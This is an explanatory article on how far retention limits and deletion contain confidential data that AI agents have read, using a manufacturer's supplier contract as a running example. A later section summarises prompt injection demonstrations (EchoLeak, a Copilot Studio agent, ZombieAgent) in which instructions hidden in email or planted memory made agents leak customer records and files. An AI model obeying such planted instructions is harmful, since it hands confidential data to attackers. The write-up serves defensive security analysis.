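# How well data retention limits contain information that AI agents have already accessed

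## What AI agents keep and what a retention limit does

A data retention limit is a rule that deletes stored data after a set time. Companies have long applied such limits to email, customer records and server logs, and can also apply them to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools to open documents, query databases, run commands and send messages. An agent doing office work can go through a lot of confidential material in a day, and the software around the model saves copies of much of it. How well a retention limit protects this material depends on where the copies are and when someone who shouldn't see them gets access.

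### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. Someone gives it a task, and the software combines the task with standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, called the prompt. The software sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool ("open this file"). If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

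Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates these steps with a small programming job. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens the two files involved, edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. This takes four calls to the model. Bigger jobs take far more. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) says the agent could make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back to the user.

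When an agent reads a contract, the text becomes part of the prompt, which the software sends to the model on every later trip. If the agent opens the contract on trip 3 of a 40-trip task, the software sends the text to the model 37 times, unless it shortens the prompt along the way.

The software re-sends everything because the model keeps nothing between calls. The model works only from its context window, the text available to it while it produces one response. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) attributes every apparent act of remembering to engineering around the model. Developers who call Anthropic's models directly normally have to supply the full conversation each time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Message threads, a feature in beta, let Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, with a short retention limit. A thread expires five minutes after its last request,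 and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

Although the model keeps nothing, the company running it may store requests and responses for a period that varies by service. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering, with listed exceptions. Bolin says Codex re-sends the whole history, rather than relying on OpenAI's servers to hold it, partly to support ZDR.

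The contract doesn't normally end up inside the model either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), written for the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes between what a model learned in training, what is in its current context, and what the application saves for later. Chatting with a model almost never changes its trained parameters. What the application saves usually sits in searchable storage, much like any database of personal information, and the usual legal duties on deletion and security can apply to it. This saved data is the part that a retention limit can reach.

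### Memory, logs and checkpoints

The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, needs the software to store things for several reasons, and each reason produces its own copies.

Agent memory provides continuity by storing information outside the model and carrying it from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which this memory is a directory of files on the operator's own storage. The model requests a file operation and the operator's application carries it out. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to assume that its context might disappear at any moment and to keep recording its progress. The instruction is sensible for long jobs, but it also pushes the agent to write more down. According to Anthropic, Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, but the company recommends that operators who want a stronger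 guarantee add their own filter before anything is written to disk.

Consumer products tend to have more than one such memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents, distinguishes facts the agent saves to a dedicated memory module from information it recalls from old conversations. A user may have to delete the saved facts and the old conversations separately.

Operators also keep logs, which they need to work out why an agent did something odd. Sentry, a company that sells software monitoring, collects prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results by default in its agent integrations, according to Sentry's *Data Privacy*. If an agent uses a tool to open a file, the tool result is the file's contents, so the full text of a contract can end up in a log even if the agent never saved any of it to memory.

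Agents also keep checkpoints, which are saved states from which an interrupted task can resume. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, saves one at every step. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that a task may crash halfway or have to wait for a person to approve something. A toy program with two steps leaves four checkpoints. Editing the saved state creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged, so if someone removes a password from a running task, the earlier checkpoints will still contain it. LangChain keeps long-term memory in a separate system called a store, so an operator has to set lifetimes for both the checkpoints and the store.

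### Retention limits, and things that resemble them

A stored item's time to live, or TTL, is how long it is kept before it expires. A seven-day retention limit on agent memory gives each entry a TTL of seven days. The limit's effect depends on whether those seven days are counted from when the software saved the entry or from when anyone last used it. If they are counted from last use, an entry that the agent consults every morning never expires.

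A TTL also applies regardless of what a record contains. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose note about lunch preferences expires on the same schedule as its note of a project deadline. Similarly, a password lasts as long as a harmless note in the same store unless the operator gives them different lifetimes.

The argument for retention limits is an old one in computer security. NIST, the American standards agency, warns in its catalog of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, that information kept longer than necessary becomes a potential target for advanced attackers. Under the catalog, disposal at the end of the retention period has to cover originals, copies and archives, including system logs that may hold personal information. *FSFM* (2026), a proposal for selective forgetting in agents, applies the warning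 about attackers to agent memory and names user credentials among the things that indiscriminate retention exposes.

Some mechanisms called forgetting don't delete anything. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes systems that lower a memory's weight as it ages, so that the agent retrieves it less often. *Retention You Can Predict, Scope and Delete* (2026) notes that one well-known research prototype multiplies a recency score by 0.995 at each interval. After a thousand intervals, the score is about 0.7% of its starting value, but all the text is still stored. This may help the agent's performance, but it doesn't protect the text from an intruder who copies the whole store.

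Soft deletion has the same weakness. The software marks an item as deleted, but its content stays on disk. In the agent service documented in RF-SMART's *Messages*, a request for a session's history also returns soft-deleted messages, which the developer can filter out by checking a date field. An operator could truthfully report that those messages are "deleted" and still provide them to anyone with access to the interface. From here on, deletion means that the content itself is gone or permanently unreadable.

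The goal is to keep information that an agent has read from reaching people or systems that should not have it. Those people may be colleagues. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a team's chat channels, shares what it remembers from public channels across the whole workspace and keeps what it learns in a private channel in that channel's own store. A salary list pasted into a public channel could therefore reach coworkers who shouldn't see it.

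### Whom deletion stops

Deleting an item when its retention period ends protects it from anyone who gains access to the store afterward, but not from anyone who reads it before then or already has a copy.

Suppose the software saves an item at time *s* with a lifetime of *T*. A person who gets into the store at time *a* finds the item only if *a* is earlier than *s + T*. A retention limit only sets *T*. If that person copies the item, the copy lasts for as long as its new owner chooses to keep it.

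*Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for making emails expire. The system encrypted a message and scattered pieces of the key across a large peer-to-peer network that dropped stored data after about eight hours. This was meant to make every copy of the message unreadable at the same time, including copies that nobody knew about. The paper considers an attack in which a mail service archives a user's message, all the copies expire, and only then does an attacker take an interest and obtain the archived copy, which is now useless.

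Geambasu and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers would not know which messages they wanted until after those messages had expired, and that people with legitimate access trusted one another. If Ann sends Carla a vanishing email, for example, she has to trust Carla not to print it. They also said the design would not protect against someone with a warrant to intercept future mail. The first assumption proved to be the weak one when other researchers defeated the prototype the same year by continuously copying pieces of the keys out of the network before they expired.

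Disappearing messages in messaging apps have the same limitation. *Disappearing messages for Signal* (moxie0, 2016), which announced the feature for the messenger Signal, describes it as a way for friends to keep their message history tidy. It warns that the feature is no use when your contact is your adversary, because they can always photograph the screen. Signal's help page still includes that warning.

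An AI agent in Carla's position is software that can send email. It must be able to read the material to do the work, and while the text is in its context window, it can repeat that text through any tool the operator has given it.

### A supplier contract, stolen at three different times

A manufacturer might use an agent for purchasing. On a Monday, a buyer asks it to check a supplier's renewal quote against the current contract and draft an order. The contract includes an 18% discount that the supplier keeps confidential from its other customers. It also has a technical annex into which someone once pasted a database password.

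The agent opens the contract, and by lunchtime the log and several checkpoints contain its full text. Agent memory contains a note about the discount, as well as connection details that include the password. The manufacturer has a seven-day retention limit on all three, which actually erases the data. The limit does not cover the original contract, which stays in the document system, protected by access permissions.

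**Theft before expiry.** On Wednesday an intruder copies the memory store and the logs, which contain both secrets. The deletion that runs the following Monday does not affect the stolen copy, so the limit does not help with this contract. It does benefit the other suppliers by reducing what else the intruder gets. If the agent reads 20 contracts a day, a seven-day store holds the contents of about 140, while a one-year store would hold 7,300.

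**Theft after expiry.** Suppose the break-in instead happens on Thursday of the following week, ten days after the agent read the contract. Monday's memory entries, logs and checkpoints are gone, so the intruder finds neither the discount nor the password. The limit has protected both without anyone having to notice the intruder. But this depends on there being no forgotten fourth copy, such as one in a backup. It also depends on the intruder having arrived on Thursday. Someone who had been inside since Wednesday of the first week would have taken everything before it expired, and the operator may be unable to tell which happened.

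**A copy sent out during the task.** While comparing prices on Monday, the agent might email a rival supplier and ask it to beat "our current 18%" discount. Or it might open a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and post the password to an outside address. Moving information out of a system to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration, and agents have done it in practice. Neither a seven-day retention limit nor a one-minute limit would prevent this, because the message leaves within seconds of the agent reading the text. Restricting what the agent could open or where it could send things could have helped. Afterward, whoever runs the database can change the password so that the leaked one is useless, but nobody can do the same for the discount rate.

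A retention limit therefore prevents the leak in one of the three cases, reduces the wider damage in another and has no effect in the third. The most likely case differs between companies, and it should strongly influence how much each company spends on deletion.

The manufacturer should first list every copy made when the agent read the contract, since a TTL on memory does not clear a log. It should then identify the leaks that deletion cannot undo, because those need other defenses. Only after that should it decide how many days the limit allows. The limit has to cover summaries and other material that the software derived from the contract, and it has to allow for an order that waits three weeks for a signature while its checkpoints expire after one week. Some records must be kept regardless, because safety monitoring, a court or a law requires them. Finally, the manufacturer should test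 whether the 18% figure and the password are gone on day eight.

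## Listing every copy made when an agent reads something

The manufacturer's seven-day limit applied to agent memory, the logs and the checkpoints. But when the purchasing agent opened the supplier contract on Monday, the text also reached other places, some of which the manufacturer does not control. To know how long the 18% discount and the database password will remain stored, the manufacturer has to find each copy and determine who controls it, when its retention period starts and what removes it.

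### Copies at the model provider

The contract first reaches the provider as part of the prompt. This working copy is needed only while the model produces its response, but the manufacturer's software sends a new one each time it calls the model, until the task ends or the software removes the contract from the prompt. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a context-editing feature that clears old tool results, which an operator could use to stop re-sending a document the agent has finished with.

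Each request can also leave a record in the provider's logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which help it enforce its usage policies, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Since every request can have its own record, the 30-day limit should be counted from the last request containing the contract. If the purchase order is still open on Friday and the contract is still in the prompt, the 30 days start on Friday.

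Anthropic's two accounts of how long it keeps data from ordinary API calls differ slightly. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for deleting inputs and outputs. For planning a retention limit, 30 days is the safer assumption. Some data may be kept much longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a session as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. When a user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

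Providers also run a prompt cache, because an agent sends nearly the same prompt over and over. As a model processes a prompt, it computes key/value tensors, which are large sets of numbers that let it refer back to earlier text. The provider saves these tensors so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the unchanged beginning of the next prompt. The contract is cached in the same way as the rest of the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* includes tool results and documents among the content that the company can cache. OpenAI stores only the tensors in this cache, not the text, but they still belong in the inventory because they are computed from the contract and the model reuses them on later calls instead of processing the contract again.

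An entry in Anthropic's cache lasts at least five minutes, or one hour if the operator pays more, and each use restarts that period. An agent that calls the model every three minutes from nine to five therefore keeps the contract cached all day. Anthropic holds the entry in memory, not on disk, and deletes it "promptly, though not immediately" after it expires.

On OpenAI's newer models, developers can set an option named "ttl" to 30 minutes or 12 hours. This option sets the minimum time OpenAI keeps a cache entry, so choosing 30 minutes does not ensure that OpenAI will delete a password in the entry by then. OpenAI sets the maximum separately and does not keep tensors on its local GPU machines for more than 24 hours.

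A shared cache can also leak a little information. Someone could submit guesses at a prompt and learn from the cache hits whether anyone had recently sent the same text. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate cache key to help prevent this. The risk is small for a manufacturer that uses its account only for itself, but larger for a software company that runs purchasing agents for competing manufacturers through one account.

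The copies likely to last longest at the provider are those the manufacturer stores there on purpose. If the buyer uploads the contract as a file so that the agent can consult it all week, the provider, whether OpenAI or Anthropic, keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the operator. OpenAI also keeps vector stores, which are searchable indexes of uploaded documents, until someone deletes them.

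Operators can create other stored copies without meaning to. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for calling its models, stores response data for at least 30 days by default. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google's Interactions API stores prompts, responses and the state of the conversation unless the developer sets "store" to false. Mistral's *Zero data retention* explains that the French company also stores uploaded files and conversations so that customers can return to them.

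The table below gives the periods that these four providers documented as of early December 2026.

| Provider | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI | Cached key/value tensors | 24 hours at most |
| OpenAI | Responses API data | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | Conversations, agents, batches, files, vector stores | Until the customer deletes them; files can have an expiry date |
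| Anthropic | Ordinary API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompt cache | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour from last use |
| Anthropic | Message threads | Up to 1 hour from last use |
| Anthropic | Batch jobs | 29 days |
| Anthropic | Containers in which the model runs code | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Anthropic | Flagged inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
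| Google Cloud | Caches, in memory and on disk | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud | Queries sent to Google Search to support an answer | Up to 3 days |
| Google Cloud | Sessions of the Deep Research agent | 7 days |
| Google Cloud | Prompts and outputs of answers that use Google Maps | 30 days |
| Mistral | Supported requests under ZDR | Only as long as it takes to generate the output |
| Mistral | Agents, conversations, libraries, files | Outside ZDR, with no fixed period in its ZDR guide |

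The same model can also have a different retention schedule depending on where the manufacturer buys it. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, so Anthropic refers the customer to Amazon's retention documents. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, removes their in-memory caches within an hour of last use, but extended caches can last 24 hours. The inventory should therefore name both the service that receives the requests and the company that trained the model.

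### Copies at the manufacturer

The manufacturer has more control over its memory store if it runs the store itself. With OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, developers can save session history in their own database or on OpenAI's servers, and can add encryption with an expiry time to either. These options look almost interchangeable in the code, but history saved on OpenAI's servers belongs in the "until the customer deletes them" row of the table.

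When a retention period starts depends on the software. OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* describes an experimental feature of the search engine, which can also store an agent's memories. The feature measures a memory's age from the last time its content changed, so each new message restarts the retention period for the whole session.

OpenSearch's memories can outlast an age limit in several other ways. Retention is off until an administrator turns it on, and pinned memories are exempt. Administrators can limit history memories only by number, not by age. Deleting a session by hand also leaves behind the more detailed working memories under that session. By default, the cleanup job doesn't delete these until they are at least seven days old, and it never deletes them if the store has no retention policy. An engineer who deletes Monday's session on Tuesday to remove the password could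 leave it in the store for about another week.

The next copies are in traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. The manufacturer decides what goes into them but often pays another company to store them, as Sentry's customers do. Developers can also have Anthropic export traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Anthropic points out that, once delivered, the traces fall under the retention and access rules of whichever service the operator chose. On Google Cloud, operators can turn on a setting, off by default, that writes requests and responses to a database table. An engineer who turns it on to investigate a fault may well forget to turn it off, and the table will then keep growing.

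Some records of employees' work last far longer than a typical server log. Anthropic makes session transcripts from apps on employees' computers, such as its coding tool Claude Code, available to their organization through its Compliance API. It stores those transcripts for six years by default, unless the organization has set a finite period. If the buyer checked the quote in one of these apps instead of the company's own purchasing system, the contract could be kept about 300 times as long as the seven-day limit. Transcripts of sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud have no default retention period.

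Backups copy whatever is in the live store. Amazon's database service DynamoDB, which could hold an agent's memory, offers continuous backups that let a customer restore a table to any moment within a recovery window. Customers can set the window to between 1 and 35 days, according to AWS's *Enable point-in-time recovery in DynamoDB*, and the default is 35. The price is the same for any length, so customers save no money by shortening it.

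The retention period for an item's backups effectively starts when the live item is removed, because until then every new point in the recovery window includes it. Deleting the entire table doesn't avoid this delay. If continuous backup was on, AWS automatically takes a final snapshot of the table and keeps it for 35 days.

Restoring a database from a backup can cancel expiry. AWS's *Restore a table in DynamoDB* states that the customer must manually set the TTL again on the restored table. Suppose the manufacturer's database fails and an engineer restores last week's version. Notes that had expired since then come back, and they stay for good unless someone sets the TTL again.

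### Copies in other companies' tools

To judge the supplier's quote, the agent might search the web or ask a credit-rating service about the supplier. It might reach the service through an MCP server, a program that connects agents to an outside tool using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Whatever the agent puts into its query then goes to a company outside both the manufacturer and the model provider. That company controls its copy and will delete it only if its own policy or a contract requires it to. The retention period for that copy starts when the query arrives. OpenAI states that data sent to an MCP server falls under the server's own retention policy. Anthropic notes that when an agent fetches a web page, the website's publisher may keep the address it requested.

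Even a short search query can disclose a secret. If the agent searches for the supplier's name together with "18% renewal discount", it has revealed the discount without sending a page of the contract. When Google's models use Google Search to support an answer, Google Cloud stores queries derived from the user's prompt for up to three days, and the customer cannot turn this storage off. Google does not associate the stored queries with the customer or its users, which reduces the exposure, but a query that names both the supplier and the discount still reveals the secret.

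The company that sells a finished agent product may also hold a copy. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer wanted to give the agent access to most of their company's data, possibly including production and customer data, provided that sessions disappeared after two weeks or a month. According to the reply, Cursor's ZDR agreements stopped OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from storing prompts and code, but Cursor itself stored the transcripts of its cloud agents and snapshots of the virtual machines they ran on. At the time of the exchange, customers could archive those sessions but could not delete them themselves or set a retention period for their organization.

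### What zero data retention covers

Cursor's customer had run into the main limitation of ZDR, which is that it binds only one company and covers only some of its services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral apply it to the text of ordinary requests. Under ZDR, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and does not save Responses API data, even if the developer's code turns storage on. Customers have to apply to each company for ZDR, and Mistral requires a legitimate reason.

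None of the three covers features that need to store data to work, such as uploaded files, batch jobs and hosted agent sessions. Mistral also excludes document libraries and any traces that a customer sends to its monitoring product. These exclusions matter more for running agents than for asking a model single questions, because agents depend heavily on files and saved sessions.

Developers can use features that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. If an organization has Anthropic's arrangement for health data, the API returns an error for most requests that use an ineligible feature. For ZDR customers, the request goes through, and the feature's own retention period applies to that data. If a developer at the manufacturer moved the nightly contract checks into a batch job to save money, every test would still pass, but the job would create copies that are kept for 29 days.

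Some models are outside ZDR too. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. These now include Claude Fable 5.2, which customers cannot use under ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorizes it. An organization can turn on retention for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others, so the manufacturer could use Fable 5.2 for jobs that don't involve confidential contracts. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude models from ZDR for particular customers after telling them in writing.

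Safety and legal exceptions apply even to requests covered by ZDR. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifier results and may hold flagged content for two years, as it may for any other customer. OpenAI scans images and files and keeps an image for manual review if it may show child sexual abuse.

Zero data retention on Google's platform takes several steps rather than a single agreement. For Google's own models, Google Cloud tells customers to set "store" to false and leave request logging and session resumption off, among other things. Customers who cannot allow data on disk must also turn off part of the cache. Some products cannot meet the standard. The Deep Research agent, for example, always stores its sessions for seven days.

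An approval from one company doesn't apply at another, either. If a manufacturer has ZDR with OpenAI and later buys the same models through Google Cloud, its logs there can be kept for up to 30 days until it gets a separate approval for that project. Setting "store" to false doesn't change this.

ZDR is still worth having because it removes the ordinary 30-day log entry from the inventory, provided the purchasing agent uses only eligible features and an eligible model. It doesn't change the entries for the memory store, traces, backups and outside tools. Anthropic warns that ZDR may not apply to data that third parties receive or store, and no provider could promise that it would.

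### Why copies outlast their limits

A stored item usually remains after its TTL runs out until a program finds and deletes it. OpenSearch's retention job runs every 24 hours by default, and administrators can set the interval anywhere from one hour to a week. Until the job runs, searches still return memories that are past their limit, so the agent can still find and use a password that should have been deleted. The job doesn't run at all if the installation is set up to serve several tenants.

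DynamoDB has a looser deletion guarantee. It typically deletes expired items within a few days, as spare capacity allows, according to AWS's *Why aren't the items with expired Time to Live deleted*. Until then, they still appear in reads and searches. Developers can add a filter that stops the agent from using expired items, but as with soft deletion, the content remains in the database.

Providers can also be slow to finish deleting data. When a customer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from the visible history immediately but allows itself 30 days to delete it from back-end storage. OpenAI removes objects made with its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, 30 days after the customer deletes them. For its newer agent sessions, OpenAI gives no time limit and warns that "Physical cleanup may continue asynchronously."

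These delays add up. Suppose the manufacturer gives agent memory a TTL of seven days, runs its deletion job every 24 hours and keeps backups for 35 days. All three periods are assumptions, and the manufacturer would put in its own, although the second matches OpenSearch's default and the third DynamoDB's. Counting from Monday, when the software saved the note about the discount:

- On day 7, the note reaches its limit.
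- By day 8, the deletion job has run and removed it from the live store.
- By day 43, the last backup that includes the note has expired.

An item can survive for up to *T + d + b*, where *T* is the lifetime set by the policy, *d* is the longest delay in the deletion job, and *b* is how long backups last. Here that is 7 + 1 + 35 = 43 days, about six times the policy's limit. The note can last longer if the deletion job fails, someone edits or pins the note, or someone restores a backup.

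Most of the 43 days come from the backups, so shortening the backup window helps most. If the manufacturer cuts the memory TTL from seven days to one, the total falls only to 37 days. If it keeps the seven-day TTL and shortens the backup window to seven days, the total falls to 15, but it can no longer undo damage that nobody notices for more than a week. That seems acceptable for an agent's working notes, which the agent can mostly rebuild from the original documents, but not for the company's order records. The two should therefore be in separate databases.

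Reading an old note also creates new copies, each with its own retention period. If the agent retrieves the discount just before the job runs on day 8, the figure goes into a new prompt, which the provider may keep in its logs until day 38. The agent's software may also write a summary that includes the figure.

Information remains stored until the last copy is deleted. In this example, the provider's log is gone by day 38 and the memory backups by day 43. If those were the only copies, the manufacturer could truthfully tell its supplier that all records of the discount would be gone within 43 days. But if the buyer also uploaded the contract to the provider without setting an expiry date, that copy has no deletion date, whatever the company does about memory.

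Different people can reach different copies, though, so it makes sense to work out the longest lifetime separately for each kind of theft. An intruder in the manufacturer's network can take the memory store and perhaps the backups, but not the provider's abuse-monitoring logs. Saved sessions at the provider are more exposed than those logs, because anyone with the right API key, including a thief, can list a project's past agent sessions at OpenAI and retrieve the saved messages and tool calls. For this manufacturer, the first priority is an expiry date on the uploaded file, and the second is a shorter backup window. Both would do more to protect the supplier's secret than cutting the memory TTL from seven days to five.

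## What deletion cannot undo after information has been read or sent out

The 43-day figure covers the copies that the manufacturer and its service providers have set to expire. The purchasing agent also makes copies with no expiry date, because it uses what it reads to draft orders, answer the buyer's questions and write to other companies. Some of these copies go to people who should have them, but others can end up with a rival or a thief, or in a model's weights, where the manufacturer's deletion timers cannot remove them.

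### Copies that leave through ordinary work

If a part costs €100 on the supplier's price list, the draft order shows €82, and anyone with the price list can work out the discount. A search of the purchasing system for "18%" would find nothing. The company will keep the order for years as a business record, long after the agent's note about the discount has expired.

The agent might also email four managers a spreadsheet that compares the renewal quote with other offers. Each manager then has a copy and can forward it. The buyer knows the discount once she has read the agent's answer, and she will still know it if she takes a job with another of the supplier's customers. Outside services keep the agent's queries in their logs according to their own retention schedules.

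Most of these copies are harmless, because the buyer needed the figure and the order goes to the supplier that granted the discount. A copy matters when the manufacturer can't get it back and its reader either shouldn't have it or could pass it to someone who shouldn't.

### What complete deletion would mean

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a person gives data to a company, the company uses it as usual, and the person later asks the company to delete it. In the ideal world, the person never supplied the data. The company has deleted the data properly if nobody can tell the two worlds apart afterward, even by examining everything the company still stores and everything it has sent to others.

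Let *D* be any test that looks at this evidence and outputs 1 or 0. Deletion succeeds if, for every such test,

|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small.

In the contract example, the supplier is the person who gave the data and the manufacturer is the company. Suppose the agent has emailed a rival supplier and asked it to beat "our current 18%". A test could check whether the rival has received that email. The probability that it has is 1 in the real world and 0 in the ideal world. The difference is 1, the largest possible, however soon the manufacturer erases its own copies. Garg and colleagues conclude that a company that reveals data to outsiders can no longer fully honor a request to delete it.

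They also give a weaker, conditional definition for companies that need to share data. In their example, a small storage company rents space from a larger one and forwards every deletion request to it. If the larger company deletes what it should, neither ends up with the data. This definition compares only what everyone still stores and ignores what they sent each other earlier. It fits the manufacturer's dealings with a database host quite well, but not its dealings with the rival, which has no duty to forward or obey deletion requests and whose sales manager has already read the email.

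Even if the rival agreed to delete the email, the manufacturer couldn't check that it had. Garg and colleagues assume throughout that the company is honest, because a dishonest one could keep a secret copy, and in general nobody can prove they don't have one.

Other researchers thought this definition demanded too much. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) proposed one that treats deletion and secrecy as separate requirements. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that no public bulletin board could satisfy Garg and colleagues' definition, because people post messages there for others to see. Under its alternative, "deletion-as-control", a company's stored data and later behavior must not depend on the deleted data, except through effects that the data has already had on other people.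 For example, if Bob reposted Alice's message before she deleted it, his copy can stay.

Even after the agent's email, the manufacturer could meet this standard by erasing its own copies of the contract. If the rival had replied that it could beat 18%, that reply could stay in the manufacturer's mailbox for the same reason as Bob's repost. Deletion-as-control seems a fair account of what a company owes someone who asks it to delete their data, but it is the wrong test for containment, because a company can pass it while its supplier's secret is in a competitor's inbox. The stricter definition is a better test of containment, and it restricts what the agent may send as soon as the agent opens the contract.

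### Self-destructing messages

Vanish, the 2009 system for expiring emails, was an attempt to get around this problem by making every copy of the information expire.

By default, Vanish split each message's key into 10 pieces scattered across its peer-to-peer network, and any seven were enough to rebuild it. Geambasu and colleagues had foreseen that an attacker might join the network under many false identities and collect the pieces before they expired, which they estimated would cost about $860,000 a year. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover 99% of messages for $5,900 a year.

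The estimate was so far off partly because computers in the network copied what they stored to new computers as soon as those joined, and to their neighbors about every half hour. An attacker could take up a position for three minutes, copy almost everything stored nearby, and move on. One false participant could cover 160 positions in the eight hours that a piece lasted.

The Vanish team also greatly underestimated how steeply an attacker's chance of recovering a message rises with the chance of catching each piece. They treated the two as roughly proportional. With the default setting, which requires seven of 10 pieces, an attacker who catches each piece half the time can read 17% of messages. That share rises to 88% if the attacker catches each piece 80% of the time, and to almost 99% at 90%.

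Wolchok and colleagues ran a public demonstration that decrypted supposedly expired messages, and they deleted the data they had collected after a week. A real attacker would not have had to delete it. The researchers considered several ways to strengthen the network, but thought these would probably not raise the cost of an attack enough. They also worried that Vanish would make people careless, because people who believe that messages destroy themselves have less reason to delete them or to watch what they write. Similarly, an engineer who has heard that the agent's memory clears every week may be less careful about pasting a password into a contract.

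A better-built Vanish still couldn't have contained the supplier's discount, because an expiring key protects only the copies that nobody has opened.

### How quickly agents have leaked data

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider can get an agent to hand over data in seconds. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The three cases below were demonstrations, and the companies have since fixed the flaws.

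**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and any files the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email from outside could make Copilot leak confidential details from this material. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question later, without clicking on anything, and the data left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen. The security firm Aim Labs built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and the attack did work on a real product, but it has no known victims.

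A retention limit on Copilot's own history would not have stopped EchoLeak, which took data from the original emails and files. A limit on the mailbox might have helped a little, because deleting old email would have left less to steal, and the malicious message might have expired before the employee asked a relevant question.

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity replicated a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made with Microsoft's tools, and connected the replica to a customer database. When the researchers emailed the replica, it replied within seconds with customer records. Sharbat estimated that it could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. Zenity reported the problem on February 21, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on April 24. A retention limit would not have prevented the leak, because the agent was reading live records that a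 company needs to serve its customers.

A retention limit could have helped most in the ZombieAgent case. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks on ChatGPT accounts connected to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. The researchers could reach email and files in those services, as well as past conversations and ChatGPT's saved memories about the user. In the main version, the data left through OpenAI's servers before the user saw anything. Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16. Public disclosure followed in January, and Mitchell (2026) covered it in *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI*.

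A short retention limit on saved memories and old conversations would have left less for the attack to collect. In another version, the researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data whenever the user wrote to it, even in a new chat. A seven-day TTL counted from when the software saved the memory would have ended that attack after a week, unless the attacker planted the instructions again. A TTL counted from last use might never have ended it, because ChatGPT consulted the planted memory before every answer.

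Attackers have also used this technique against working AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found such attacks, and that the results included stolen data and credentials. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software, and the article names no victims and gives no amounts. It supports the claim that such attacks happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

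In all three demonstrations, the data left so quickly that even a five-minute retention limit, like the one on Anthropic's message threads, would not have stopped it.

### Model weights

The contract could also end up in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, if the buyer pastes it into a personal account on a consumer chatbot. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was asking Free, Pro and Max users to choose whether it could train on their chats. The change did not cover commercial plans. If a user agreed, Anthropic would keep their chats for five years but leave any deleted chats out of future training.

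A user who lets Anthropic train on their chats and later changes their mind can only stop future use. Chats they had already allowed stay in training runs that are under way, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, and in models already trained, according to an October 2025 copy of an Anthropic help page. Anthropic also warns, in its account of users' privacy rights, that the right to deletion is limited and that requests about its training data are complex to act on.

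The manufacturer could also fine-tune a model (train it further) on records of past purchases, including the contract. Deleting those records on schedule would not remove anything the model had learned from them.

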